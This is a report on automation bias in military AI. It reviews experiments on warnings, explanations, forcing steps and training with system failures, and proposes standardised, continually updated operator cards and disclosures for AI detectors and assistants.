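### The value of a single figure

An accurate, measured reliability figure for the system in use is worth giving to operators. People judge reliability badly without one, and the Canadian results suggest they can use it well when it appears with the system's answer. The case for a label such as "extensively tested" is much weaker, because it can increase reliance on bad advice as easily as on good advice.

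None of these experiments compared military operators who knew a modern AI system's true error rate with operators who were told nothing about its reliability. Such a trial need not be large. If operators who were told nothing followed wrong advice 8% of the time, roughly the cadets' rate, and knowing the true error rate halved that, researchers would need about 550 rounds with wrong advice in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At five such rounds per person, each group would need about 110 people, or somewhat more because one person's answers tend to resemble each other. The trial should also count how often operators reject right advice, because a warning that made them reject all advice would appear to eliminate automation bias.

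Even an accurate reliability figure can mislead if it averages over different conditions. Suppose a detector is right 95% of the time over desert and 60% over snow, and one picture in seven shows snow. Its overall accuracy is 90%, so operators given that figure are meant to override the detector only when they are more than 90% sure. An operator who is 80% sure about a vehicle in snow would defer to the detector, even though the operator is more likely to be right. Over desert, an operator who is 93% sure would overrule the detector, even though the detector is more likely to be right. Operators who used the figure as intended would therefore show automation bias in snow and algorithm aversion in the desert.

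## Which forms of disclosure work best, and what must go with them?

An average accuracy figure can mislead operators about how a system performs in both desert and snow, so an obvious improvement is to tell them where it fails. In experiments, such warnings have helped with some tasks and made no clear difference to others. Explanations of how a system reached its answer have helped less. Over-reliance fell most clearly when people were made to think before accepting advice or experienced the system's failures in training.

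Few experiments report both how often people followed wrong advice and how often they rejected right advice, so some comparisons must rely on estimates. Most of the participants were civilians.

### Warnings about weak spots

A behaviour description is a short statement of how well an AI handles one kind of case. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested such descriptions on 225 paid online workers. Each worker checked hotel reviews for fakes, labelled satellite images or identified birds. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's answers, and some also saw a warning on the kinds of case the AI handled badly. In the satellite task, for example, the AI confused clouds with glaciers and meadows with golf courses.

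The researchers scripted the AI's answers and told participants that it was 90% accurate. It was right on 19 of 20 ordinary cases, but on only 2 of 5 cases in one weak group and 1 of 5 in another, which made it 73% accurate overall.

People who had both the AI and the warnings beat people working alone by about 14 percentage points on reviews and 8 on birds. They did not clearly beat people who had the AI without the warnings. With about 25 people in each group, a difference had to be at least roughly 8 points to be statistically significant.

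The warnings helped most when people had to tell apart two similar species of woodpecker. People who saw only the AI's answers did worse at this than people with no AI, because they deferred to it on birds they could have told apart themselves. The warnings removed that harm, but they made no measurable difference to accuracy on satellite images, where people were already right about 90% of the time without the AI and could spot its mistakes without being warned.

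On hotel reviews, people did no better on the cases that carried warnings. People working alone scored only 56%, so learning that the AI was probably wrong did not help participants judge the review. But there were only two possible answers, so if the AI is right 20% of the time, the opposite answer is right 80% of the time. Someone who reversed the AI's answer in both weak groups and accepted it everywhere else would have got 26 of 30 reviews right without reading any of them. The AI alone got 22 right, and participants averaged fewer.

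A warning should state what to do as well as what the system gets wrong. An analyst who reads "Only 1 in 5 launcher labels is right over snow" still has to work out how to respond, so the warning should add "Confirm launchers over snow with a second sensor." Cabrera and colleagues advise keeping descriptions short and limiting them to common or serious failures, because people start to ignore alerts that appear constantly.

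Marking the difficult cases may also make people more willing to follow the AI on the ordinary ones, as calibrated reliance requires. Cabrera and colleagues report such an effect, although their tests did not show a clear difference between the two groups that had the AI. But as with Maven's new flags, operators may take the absence of a warning to mean they can trust the AI, so conditions that nobody has tested need a warning too.

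The order of the information also matters. Romeo and Conti describe a 2022 experiment by Nourani and colleagues in which people who saw a system's strengths first relied on it more and made more errors, while those who saw its weaknesses first made fewer errors but underrated it. A briefing that opens with a detector's successes in the desert could weaken the warning about snow that follows.

### Facts about the training data

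Some researchers have proposed "data-centric explanations", which work like a data card for a system's users. According to *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023), these cover the amount of data, where it came from, who collected it and how people labelled it. They also cover the gender, race, age and country mix of the people in the data, along with recommended uses and potential problems.

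Such facts could easily raise trust without helping people judge when to rely on the system. An analyst who reads that experts labelled every image carefully may trust the detector more everywhere, including over snow, where it has learned almost nothing. To find out whether this happens, researchers have to record which answers people accept. Trust ratings are a poor guide, as they were in the Canadian experiments. Cabrera and colleagues found no significant change in trust ratings even where the warnings changed people's answers.

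An experiment with 40 students who assessed loan applications offers some indirect evidence. Romeo and Conti report that Dikmen and Burns (2022) gave some of the students knowledge about lending alongside the AI's predictions, and that those students relied less on wrong predictions. The students learned about the task, not about the model's training data, but the result suggests that background facts help when people can compare them with the case in front of them. For example, the disclosure "No images of vehicles under white netting" is useful to an analyst who can recognise white netting.

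### Explanations and layered displays

An explanation is meant to show why a system gave a particular answer, for instance by highlighting the parts of an image that most influenced it. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations protect people from a faulty model. In the study, 457 clinicians used written cases and chest X-rays to diagnose patients who had acute respiratory failure. Their accuracy without AI was 73.0%. They then saw some cases with predictions from an ordinary model and others with predictions from a systematically biased model. About half of the clinicians also saw explanations.

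| Change in accuracy from 73.0% | Predictions only | Predictions and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The explanations recovered only about 2 of the 11 points that clinicians lost when using the biased model. That gain could be due to chance, since the 95% interval ran from −2.7 to +7.2 points. The experiment is therefore consistent with a modest benefit, but not with one large enough to cancel the harm.

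According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations showed clinicians that the biased models were using irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. But a clinician still had to notice the highlighted bone, recognize that it was irrelevant to the diagnosis, and conclude that the model was unreliable for this patient. An operator who receives a raw fact about training data has to make a similar inference. Jabbour and colleagues did not test a plain warning such as "do not rely on this model for patients over 80", which would have given clinicians that conclusion directly.

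Explanations also added little in a trial with 35 neurosurgeons that *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rates as having a low risk of bias. The surgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI predictions and to 88.5% when explanations were added, but the second gain was not statistically significant. These averages combine cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong, so they don't show whether the explanations helped surgeons catch the AI's mistakes. Romeo and Conti describe a study of 92 radiologists that separated the two. Highlighted images improved accuracy only when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the highlighting tended to promote over-diagnosis, probably because the radiologists concentrated on the highlighted areas and neglected the rest.

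A maze-solving experiment with 731 people gave a more favourable result. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found that explanations can reduce over-reliance under certain conditions, and they analysed people's choices in terms of costs and benefits, according to Romeo and Conti. In simplified form, and assuming that a check always finds the mistake, checking is worthwhile when:

e × C > t

Here e is the chance that the advice is wrong, C is the loss from acting on wrong advice, and t is the effort of checking. If a false detection wastes an hour of drone time and a check takes three minutes, checking is worthwhile when more than 5% of detections are wrong. An analyst could skip the check over desert, where 2% are wrong, but not over snow, where 40% are. If a false detection could lead to a strike, C is so large that almost any feasible check is worth making.

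A warning about a system's weak spots helps the operator estimate how likely it is to be wrong. A good explanation reduces the time needed to check the system's output, for example by showing the original image beside the label. A heat map that is hard to interpret may do neither.

Layered displays for drone operators show a recommended plan, then the reasons for it, then how uncertain the system is. More detail does not reliably help people spot bad recommendations. Tatasciore and Loft (2025) had 160 students manage uncrewed vehicles with a similarly transparent recommender, and added feedback meant to calibrate their trust. Romeo and Conti report that the feedback did not help the students recognise wrong recommendations. In the four-interface experiment described earlier, the most detailed display made people follow more of the system's advice, both right and wrong.

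One reason may be that people often follow a system to save effort. According to Romeo and Conti, Alami and colleagues (2025) suggest this after a drone-control simulation with 30 people. An operator with too much to do may skip the extra layers or treat their presence as a sign of quality. But hiding the detail also has a drawback. Kupfer and colleagues (2023) found that people choosing job candidates checked less when given a single overall score than when given separate scores for education, skills and personality, although their decisions were no worse. For a drone operator, the top layer should probably show any warning that applies to the current plan, with the reasons available on request.

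### Making people think before they accept advice

A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts the habit of accepting advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three of them on crowd workers who looked at photographs of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. Some participants had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then change their answer. Others had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, and others had to click to request it. For comparison, some immediately saw the suggestion with an explanation, and some had no AI. The analysis covered 199 people.

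The AI's answers were again scripted, and it misidentified the ingredient in a quarter of the scored questions. The published results give accuracy on all questions (A) and on those with wrong advice (W). Accuracy on the questions with right advice is therefore roughly (A − 0.25W) ÷ 0.75.

| Choosing the ingredient to remove | No AI | Advice and explanation at once | Forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
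| Followed wrong advice | Not applicable | 64% | 48% |
| Correct when advice was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Correct when advice was right (estimate) | 40% | 72% | 67% |
| Correct overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

With the forcing steps, people followed wrong advice a quarter less often. But their overall accuracy didn't improve, apparently because they also used right advice less, although that estimated 5-point drop is small enough to be due to chance. Even with a forcing step, people did much worse on the questions with wrong advice than people who had no AI.

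If the same gains and losses applied elsewhere, a forcing step would raise accuracy only when more than about 21% of the advice was wrong (5 ÷ 24). For a detector that gets 50 of 1,000 calls wrong, a forcing step on every call would correct about 10 wrong calls and spoil about 48 right ones. A commander might still want the step if acting on a wrong call does more than five times as much harm as rejecting a right one. If the detector got 400 of 1,000 calls wrong over snow, the step would correct 76 and spoil 30.

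Militaries should therefore require such checks mainly where a system is known to be weak or where a mistake would be grave. Commanders can't target the checks this way unless they know the conditions in which the system is weak, which is one of the better arguments for disclosing limits by condition. Blanket checks are also slow. Maven can reportedly process 5,000 targets a day, so a 30-second wait on each would add about 42 hours of waiting a day, spread across all its reviewers.

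Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference between the forcing steps of deciding first, waiting and asking for the advice. The benefit was smaller on a stricter measure, which required people to choose the best replacement as well as the right ingredient to remove. On that measure, people followed wrong advice 30% of the time without a forcing step and 26% with one, which was not a significant difference. People who enjoy effortful thinking gained more from the forcing steps on this measure than people who don't, so a unit can't assume a forced check will work equally well for everyone.

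Other experiments give some support to having people decide before they see the AI's answer. Romeo and Conti report that Agudo and colleagues (2024) found people judging a defendant's guilt were more likely to agree with a wrong AI assessment if they saw it before forming their own view. But medical readers who decided first sometimes stuck to a wrong initial answer, and when the AI agreed with them, they could later trust it too much. *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* describes a trial in which 50 doctors planned a patient's care before and after seeing AI advice. Because every doctor decided first, the trial can show how advice changes a plan, but not whether deciding first protects people from bad advice.

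For an analyst using a chatbot, the equivalent step would be to write down what a ship's manifest shows before asking what the ship is carrying, and then compare the two. An analyst who is using the chatbot because there are too many documents to read can't do this, and has to check the answer afterwards by opening the sources behind its most important claims.

### Meeting failures in training

Warning people that a system can fail affects them much less than letting them see it fail. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) trained engineering students to supervise a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised alarms, diagnosed faults and recommended repairs. The researchers told all the students that the aid could fail and that they should check it. During training, the aid worked perfectly for half the students and missed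 two of ten faults for the rest. The researchers made sure the second group knew about the missed faults.

In the 100-minute test that followed, the aid handled the first nine faults correctly and missed the tenth. That fault was overlooked by 80% of the students who had only been warned, compared with 18% of those who had experienced misses in training. These percentages are consistent with 8 of 10 students and 2 of 11, so the true rates are very uncertain, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

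The students who had only been warned caught up quickly. When the aid missed another fault, just 22% of them overlooked it, because they had now seen it fail. In air defence, however, the first missed missile may kill people, so crews need to see their system fail before they deploy.

The lesson was also narrow. The aid misdiagnosed the final fault, and about 74% of the students followed its diagnosis, with almost no difference between the groups. A fifth of those who followed it had looked at all the information that proved it wrong. An earlier study by Manzey, Bahner and colleagues found the reverse pattern. Students who had seen wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more carefully but did not watch more closely for missed alarms. Training on false launcher labels might therefore do little to help an analyst notice an unmarked launcher.

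Reliance drills apply the same idea to a working unit. Instructors stage an error, such as a wrong label or a deleted detection, and see whether anyone catches it. Drills can keep people checking a system that rarely fails. If a detector is wrong once in 200 calls and an analyst handles 50 calls a shift, the analyst will meet about one real error every four shifts. Adding one staged error per shift would raise the total to about five errors every four shifts.

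During drills, instructors must keep staged errors away from any system that could act on them. They should stage each kind of failure the unit might face and count how often people reject correct advice. Early results will be rough. If a crew catches 14 of 20 staged errors, its true rate could be anywhere from 48% to 85%. Bahner and colleagues tested their students on the day of the training, so their results don't show how often a unit would have to repeat a drill.

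### Can training and instructions prevent automation bias?

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed earlier studies and concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. They found this bias in experts as well as novices, and in teams as well as individuals. They also concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency, a failure to monitor automation properly that occurs when other tasks compete for the operator's attention.

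None of the measures eliminated the problem, so the positive results fit this conclusion better than they first appear to. Two of the 11 students who had practised with misses still overlooked the next one, and people with a forcing step still followed nearly half the wrong advice. "Cannot prevent" is right if it means that some bias will remain, but what people learn about a system can still make a difference.

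| Measure | Competing tasks | When it took effect | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| General warning that the aid can fail | Two | Before the session | 80% overlooked the first missed fault |
| The same warning, plus practice with misses | Two | Before the session | 18% overlooked it |
| Specific warning about a weak spot | None | On the case itself | Removed the harm on one of two weak groups of birds |
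| Forcing step | None | At each decision | Wrong advice followed fell from 64% to 48% |

The general warning came before the session, and the students had to remember it while they recorded a reading every minute and responded to a signal about as often. It also didn't tell them which failures to expect. Cabrera's warnings appeared with the case they applied to, so the crowd workers had nothing to remember, and they could take as long as they liked. An operator who has a minute to decide and two other screens to watch may gain less from the same warning.

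"Simple practice" also differs from practice with failures. The students whose aid never failed in training had plenty of practice, but they only saw the aid work. Most military training on a good system will have the same effect unless instructors add failures on purpose.

Time affects how much people rely on AI even when they have no competing tasks. Romeo and Conti describe a 2023 study of 40 people by Cao and colleagues, in which having less time to decide made people stay closer to the AI's suggestion. Looking at the problem for longer beforehand made them trust their own judgment more. The effect was weaker for spatial reasoning than for estimating counts. A crew with little time may do better to spend more of it looking at the radar picture before the recommendation appears.

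General instructions can help. Kupfer and colleagues found that people choosing job candidates checked an AI's recommendations more thoroughly after learning that it might make errors. Stressing their responsibility for the decision had no significant effect, which suggests that warnings that mainly remind operators of their accountability may do little.

### How far the civilian results carry over

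Crowd workers and students have less at stake than soldiers and aren't under orders. Professional experience only partly protects people from bad AI advice. In a 2023 study that Romeo and Conti describe, 27 radiologists read mammograms with AI suggestions. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among the least experienced and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. Experienced analysts would probably resist bad advice better than students, but would still follow a lot of it.

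Police officers may be a closer match for some military jobs. Selten and colleagues (2023) tested 124 of them on incidents such as burglaries and stabbings. According to Romeo and Conti, they found no automation bias, but the officers were more likely to accept advice that matched their own judgment. A warning may therefore help least when a detector confirms what an operator already expects, as a hostile track would have done for the crew of the Vincennes.

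The spacecraft task is closer to air defence than most, because the students did other tasks while watching a system that nearly always worked, but it was also one of the smallest experiments. Specific warnings and practice with failures will probably help military crews, though not necessarily by the same percentages. Militaries could measure the effect by running the experiments on their own crews, with their own equipment and a realistic workload.

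### Workload, rank and standing orders

A warning is useful only if someone has time to act on it. Suppose an analyst receives 60 detections an hour and a proper check takes three minutes. The analyst can check at most 20 an hour. If 12 of the detections are over snow, an analyst who has been warned about snow can check those first, in 36 minutes. If 30 are over snow, checking them would take 90 minutes, and rewording the warning would not help. The commander has to add analysts, slow the flow of detections or put the unchecked ones on hold.

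A second reviewer helps less if they know what the first one decided. If each reviewer independently misses 30% of errors, only 9% get past both. But if the second reviewer simply agrees with the first in half of cases, about 20% get through. Rank makes this more likely, since a sergeant may hesitate to reopen a target that a colonel has approved. The second reviewer should therefore record a judgment before seeing anyone else's, and the more junior person should go first.

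Standing orders can make a warning useless. The Patriot crews, for example, would have had to disobey their training to act on a statement of the system's limits. Less formal pressure can have the same effect. If a headquarters judges its analysts by how many targets they process, each check counts against them, even if the manual covers automation bias.

Commanders can avoid this by writing the limit into the order. An order might require analysts to compare every launcher detection over snow with a second image before nominating it as a target, and to hold detections that have no second image. It should also name the officer who can waive the rule and require a record of each waiver. An officer who wants to go faster then has to take responsibility for that decision. If the record shows waivers for most detections, the unit needs more images or fewer targets, and repeating the warning won't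 help.

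## What would a standard disclosure look like, and who would keep it accurate?

An order to confirm launchers over snow is only as reliable as the test results behind it, and a software update can make those results wrong. A standard disclosure therefore needs a named owner who keeps it current, and a fixed format so that crews know where to look. The Pentagon already has parts of the format, but it designed them for people who build and test AI. Operators need a much shorter version drawn from the same records.

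### The cards the Pentagon already has

The Pentagon's AI centre, then called the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), adopted data cards in 2021. JAIC's *Enabling AI with Data Cards* presents them mainly as a way to help "future developers", who may have to retrain a model when its data changes. The centre later became part of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which now offers templates for data cards and model cards.

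CDAO's *Appendix 10. Data and Model Card Templates and Guidance* includes a table showing who supplies the information for each field. It credits the templates to a 2022 technical report on card studies by MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government. That report does not appear to be public, so outsiders can't tell what the studies found or whether any operators took part.

A later set of slides, MITRE's *DTE&A Systems Engineering Processes to Test AI Right* (2023), calls for the data's owner to supply the data card and adds an evaluation card, which records how testers will assess the model and what they find. Testers are supposed to verify the data and model cards throughout development and update the evaluation card whenever either changes.

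These cards are part of the Responsible AI Toolkit, which the Pentagon released in November 2023. *The DoD's Approach to Responsible AI & The Responsible AI Toolkit* (Brooks, 2024) described the toolkit as still a "minimum viable product" in August 2024. Brooks, then the Pentagon's lead scientist for these tools, listed a generative AI version as a next step, and the department issued one later that year. But the testing manual's requirement for cards still doesn't cover chatbots.

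The toolkit lists operators as a role, but the cards are of little use to them. CDAO's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle* prompts development teams to ask whether training or design has addressed automation bias among users, then tells them to record the answer in the data card, where an operator is unlikely to look.

The testing manual requires both cards but doesn't specify their format, and outsiders can't see how many programmes comply. Courtney, a US Navy officer, points out in *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (2026) that no binding standard governs how a data card is structured or which labelling conventions it follows. If the Army and the Navy define "launcher" differently, each can complete its card properly and still be unable to test a model on the other's data. Courtney considers standard cards the most valuable single fix for this problem.

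### Civilian standards the military could adopt

The closest civilian match is *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), a draft from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for measurement and standards. It provides templates for describing datasets and models. NIST took comments until September and plans to offer the final version to the American committee that sends proposals to ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies. Any resulting standard would be voluntary.

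Two features of the draft would suit a military. It allows "profiles", extensions that add fields for a particular use, so a defence profile could add the theatre, the sensor and an expiry date. It also recommends publishing each document in a form that software can read as well as one for people. JAIC's data scientists were already producing card data that way in 2021. The software could then show the right warning on an operator's screen without anyone retyping it.

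However, the NIST draft covers only datasets and models, on the grounds that methods for documenting whole systems are less mature. An operator uses a whole system, and the same detector will make different mistakes with a cheaper camera, or if a commander lowers the score at which a yellow box appears. The draft is also about public documents, and advises organisations to leave out sensitive details that a military tester would need.

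The other well-known standards are less like a model card. IEEE 7000, from an engineering association, sets out a process for handling ethical concerns during design, according to FedTech (2025), which lists it among the toolkit's foundations. ISO/IEC 42001 governs how an organisation manages AI. According to *AI Model Card Template*, a guide from the vendor Petronella Technology Group, the standard calls for documentation of each system's purpose, assumptions and limitations in a form that each audience can use. That is the right aim, but the organisation still has to work out what an operator can use.

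Card writers have often misjudged their readers. *Data Cards* (2022), a study of dataset documentation, found that writers tended to imagine readers with deep technical knowledge. A review by the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024) covered 37 proposed documentation methods but only 21 empirical studies of how documentation works in practice. It concluded that success depends on tailoring documents to their readers. A military could reasonably adopt the NIST templates for its testers and design a separate card for operators.

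### Four layers from one record

| Layer | Who reads it, and when | What it contains | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen warning | Operator, when a detection appears | The limit that applies to this picture, and what to do | One line |
| Operator card | Operator, in training and before a shift | Permitted uses, results by condition, usual mistakes, recent changes | One page |
| Commander's brief | Commander, while planning | Where to use the system, how much checking it needs, who can waive the checks | Two pages |
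| Technical file | Testers, legal advisers and investigators | Data, model and evaluation cards, full results, label definitions | As long as necessary |

All four should come from the same record. If testers revise the figures for how well a detector works over snow, the screen warning, the card and the brief should change together. Otherwise a commander could plan with last month's figures while the analysts see this month's.

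The screen warning should appear beside the detection, where the Canadian experiments suggest it works best. It needs at least three labels, such as "Tested here", "Weak here" and "Not tested here", because operators may take a blank space as approval. The software has to determine which label applies. It can read the drone's height and camera from the video feed, but it may have to infer whether there is snow from a weather report or the picture itself, and it will sometimes be wrong. When it can't determine the conditions, it should display "Conditions unknown".

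A commander needs to know how much extra work a system's limits will create. Suppose a detector produces 200 launcher labels a day over snow and 140 of them are wrong. If a proper check takes three minutes, checking all 200 will take ten hours of analysts' time. The brief should give that figure, so that the commander can find the analysts or choose another sensor before the operation starts. Aspen Institute's *AI Model Cards for a Policy Audience* (2024) proposes a similar document for politicians, a short plain-language card for busy people who make decisions about AI but don't build it.

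### A specimen operator card

The card below is for an invented vehicle detector. **Every number and date on it is invented.**

| Vehicle detector, version 4.2 | |
|---|---|
| Valid | 1 March to 31 August 2027, with the standard day camera only |
| Use it to | Find missile launchers in daytime drone video from below 3,000 metres |
| Don't use it to | Decide who owns a vehicle, who is inside it or whether an area is empty |
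| "Launcher" means | A vehicle carrying a visible missile tube or rail |
| Usual mistakes | Labels crane lorries as launchers; misses launchers under netting; gives an unfamiliar vehicle the nearest name it has |
| Missing from its training | All vehicles that entered service after March 2024 |
| Confidence score | Over desert, 19 in 20 labels scored above 90% were right. Ignore the score over snow |
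| New in this version | Better over farmland, worse on vehicles under netting |
| Stop and ask | After the first snow, a camera change or the arrival of a new enemy vehicle |
| Report a mistake | Press "Wrong" beside the box, or "Missed" on the picture |
| Source of results | Army test team, January 2027 |

| Where | Launchers it found | Launcher labels that were right | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
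| Desert, clear day | 92 of 100 | 92 of 102 | Look at the image before you report |
| Farmland, clear day | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 | Also search the tree lines yourself |
| Snow (lightly tested) | 6 of 20 | 6 of 20 | Search the whole picture, and confirm every launcher with a second sensor |
| Night, fog or towns | Not tested | Not tested | Work as if the detector were off |

*In the tests, 1 vehicle in 10 was a launcher. Where launchers are rarer, more of the labels will be wrong.*

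The last line can matter a great deal. If only 1 desert vehicle in 100 were a launcher, fewer than half of the detector's launcher labels there would be right. The unit's intelligence staff should therefore put a local figure in the commander's brief.

The technical file would hold what the card leaves out, such as the share of synthetic images and the recheck of the labels. It would also give the 95% interval behind "lightly tested", which is about 15% to 52% for a result of 6 out of 20.

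A disclosure for a language-model assistant would need rows for tasks instead of terrain. One row might read "Summarising English reports of up to 20 pages: 2 in 100 claims had no support in the source", and the next "Identifying cargo from a manifest: not tested". The heading should name both the application and its underlying model, because the application's builder may change the model.

### Keeping the card current

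A card describes one version of a system with one set of sensors, so some changes should cancel or suspend it automatically.

| Event | What happens to the card at once | What restores it |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining or another software change | The new version starts as "Not tested" | Testers rerun the standard tests |
| A new theatre | Rows for unfamiliar terrain change to "Not tested" | A local trial |
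| A new sensor | The whole card stops applying | A trial with that sensor |
| A serious error in the field | Every unit receives an interim warning | An investigation and a retest |
| The expiry date | The figures stay visible, marked "Out of date" | A retest, or an extension that a commander signs |

Retesting every version of a detector is practical because testers can run it on a stored set of labelled images. They need about 200 independent images for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 90% to 80% in one condition. Five conditions would take about 1,000 images. Detecting a fall from 90% to 87% would take nearly 1,800 images in each condition. When a retest finds no change, the card should therefore read "no large difference found" unless the test was big enough to rule out a small one.

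The pace will be harder to sustain for chatbots. Hegseth's strategy calls for new commercial models to be in use within 30 days of their release, but Courtney reports that authorising software for a military network routinely takes three to six months on its own. If commanders cut that time, testers will have to fill in most of the card automatically or issue it with many rows still marked "Not tested". Issuing an incomplete card is acceptable if users can see those rows.

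An expiry date prompts a retest, which can reveal changes that nobody announced. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a proposal by staff from the Pentagon and two research organisations, lists degraded sensors and shifting input data among the reasons a system's performance drifts. It calls for periodic or event-driven retests, and confidence in a system would lapse without them. The specimen card expires in August so that someone has to test the detector again before winter.

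When a disclosure expires, the system should keep working and the warnings should stay visible, since a unit in combat may have nothing better. But an officer should have to sign for using the system past that date, as they would for any other waived check.

### Reports from the field

Testers can't foresee every failure, so the people using a system need a way to correct its card. MITRE recommends collecting feedback from users regularly and tracking each problem digitally until someone resolves it. A useful report would include the system's version, the location, the image, the label and score the system gave it, and how the operator discovered the mistake. The software can fill in nearly all of this when the operator presses a button.

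The report then has to reach someone who can change the card and warn other units. Otherwise it will do no more good than the analyst's note about the school in Minab. The office that owns the card should answer everyone who files a report, whether or not it changes the card, because people who hear nothing back will probably stop reporting.

A count of error reports isn't enough to show how well a system is working. Twelve wrong labels would be alarming if the system had made only 50, but trivial if it had made 50,000, and a busy unit may report only a fraction of the errors it sees. Operators also can't report launchers they never noticed. Units should therefore check a small random sample of pictures thoroughly, including some in which the detector marked nothing.

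Suppose the card lists a 10% error rate for launcher labels over desert, and a unit checks 50 labels at random and finds 12 wrong. If the card were accurate, a result at least that bad would occur in only about one in 300 such checks, which is good reason to warn other units and retest. But if 100 units ran the check every week, chance alone would produce such a result about every three weeks, so a unit should check a second sample before anyone changes the card. A single mistake that nearly causes a wrongful strike should trigger a review without any statistical test.

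Analysts will hide mistakes if reporting them leads to punishment. A report should count first as evidence about the system. Commanders should not rank analysts or units by the number of reports they file, because a unit with many reports may be checking more carefully than the others.

### Who should check the contents?

| Who | Advantage | Weakness | Best task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Knows the training data and what changed | Wants to sell the system | Describe the data and the changes |
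| Programme office | Manages the contract | Under pressure to field on time | Own the card and keep it current |
| Independent military tester | Has secret test data and can work with real crews | Few staff | Produce the performance figures |
| Outside certifier | Has no stake in the delivery date | May lack clearances, sensors and crews | Audit the process and recheck some results |

No single contributor can complete the whole disclosure, so the person who knows most about each field should fill it in. *Data Cards* recommends this, and CDAO's table of contributors seems designed to ensure it. Amironesei and Dunietz add that one person should coordinate the work without having to write everything. In a military programme, the coordinator should work in the programme office but have no power to change the testers' figures.

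An audit that rechecks only a few results will often miss inflated ones. Suppose a card has 12 performance figures and a supplier has inflated 2 of them. A certifier who rechecks 3 at random has a 45% chance of picking at least one inflated figure, and rechecking 6 raises the chance to 77%. The certifier would do better to recheck every figure that could lead to a strike and sample the rest.

Even honest testers can mean different things by "tested". Courtney explains that each American military service sets its own rules on sample sizes, statistical methods and which attacks to simulate, and need not accept another's findings. If the Air Force certified an AI that predicts faults in aircraft engines, the Navy would still test it from the beginning before using it on ship turbines. A standard should define the terms on the card, for instance by reserving "tested" for conditions with at least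 100 separate vehicles. Congress has ordered the Pentagon to set up a team to write department-wide standards for testing AI models, and that team could write these definitions.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, proposed stricter rules in April 2026. It wants Congress to require certification before the military awards a contract. Each AI system would have to meet standards for privacy, robustness, oversight, verification and explainability, and come with a standard defence model card. The card would list gaps in the training data, the system's known failures, the conditions in which testers had validated it, those in which it is expected to perform worse, and uses for which it is not certified.

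ARI argues that design choices made before fielding largely determine whether anyone can oversee a system later. Certification would give buyers this information while they can still refuse to buy, when suppliers have the most reason to cooperate. Listing forbidden uses is also valuable because an operator under pressure will be tempted to treat anything the card omits as permitted.

But the proposal doesn't name a certifier or explain when a certificate would lapse. A supplier may not have the military's camera or crews before it wins the contract, so early results could differ from those in the field. A certificate would also go out of date as soon as the system was retrained. Certification before purchase would therefore work best if it produced the first version of a card that military testers then had to renew. Pomales and Charnetzki (2025), in *Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness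 of AI Enabled Systems*, likewise want the Pentagon to treat testing in general as a continuing process rather than a single event.

### Will anyone read it?

*Model Cards for AI Teammates* (Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues, 2025) provides the best direct evidence on whether a card helps people use a system. In the study, 60 people at a university, nearly all keen video gamers, played a surveillance game alongside a computer-controlled aircraft. Beforehand, 20 read a six-page document modelled on a model card, 20 practised with the aircraft, and 20 did neither. After four rounds, everyone took a three-question quiz on what the aircraft would do in particular situations.

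The readers averaged 1.85 out of 3, those who had practised 1.84, and the rest 1.50. If each question had two possible answers, guessing would also average 1.50. The differences were not statistically significant, but the experiment was too small to rule out a real effect. With three answers per person, researchers would need more than 90 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a gap of that size.

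Reading changed how people played. Both the readers and those who had practised were quicker to give the riskier work to the computer's aircraft, which was tougher than their own. But eight of the 20 readers said they needed one or two rounds before they could apply what they had read, and most participants thought the formulas for the aircraft's priorities were too complex to use during play. The readers also became cautious and used the automatic mode less than the others, and their scores were no higher on average. A soldier may not get two practice rounds, so a card should have no formulas and come with practice on the system. Bowers and colleagues also recommend combining reading with practice.

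Too many cards would be as bad as an unreadable one. The US Army's new battlefield platform puts more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors into a single interface, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026). If each application had a one-page card that was reissued every month, a soldier who used them all would receive nine or ten new pages a week. Soldiers should get cards only for the applications they use, and updates should show only the lines that changed. If an update changes nothing soldiers need to act on, a new version number is enough.

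The third danger is that the card becomes a formality. Programme staff could copy old text into a new card, and operators could sign to confirm they had read it. Brooks acknowledges that existing assessments can overwhelm a small team, and an overwhelmed team will probably do the minimum. More signatures would make this worse. It would help more if the software displayed "Not tested" whenever a row was blank or out of date. Every user would then see the gap, which would give the supplier a reason to complete the row.

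### Testing the card before issue

A card should have to pass a test of its own before anyone relies on it, with the pass mark that the American testing manual lacks. The test could work like this:

1. Find operators from ordinary units who have not seen the card.
2. Give half of them two minutes to read it, and give the other half the system's usual instructions.
3. The next day, show both groups a series of cases while they do a second task, with about 20 seconds for each.
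4. Record what they do, not what they remember.

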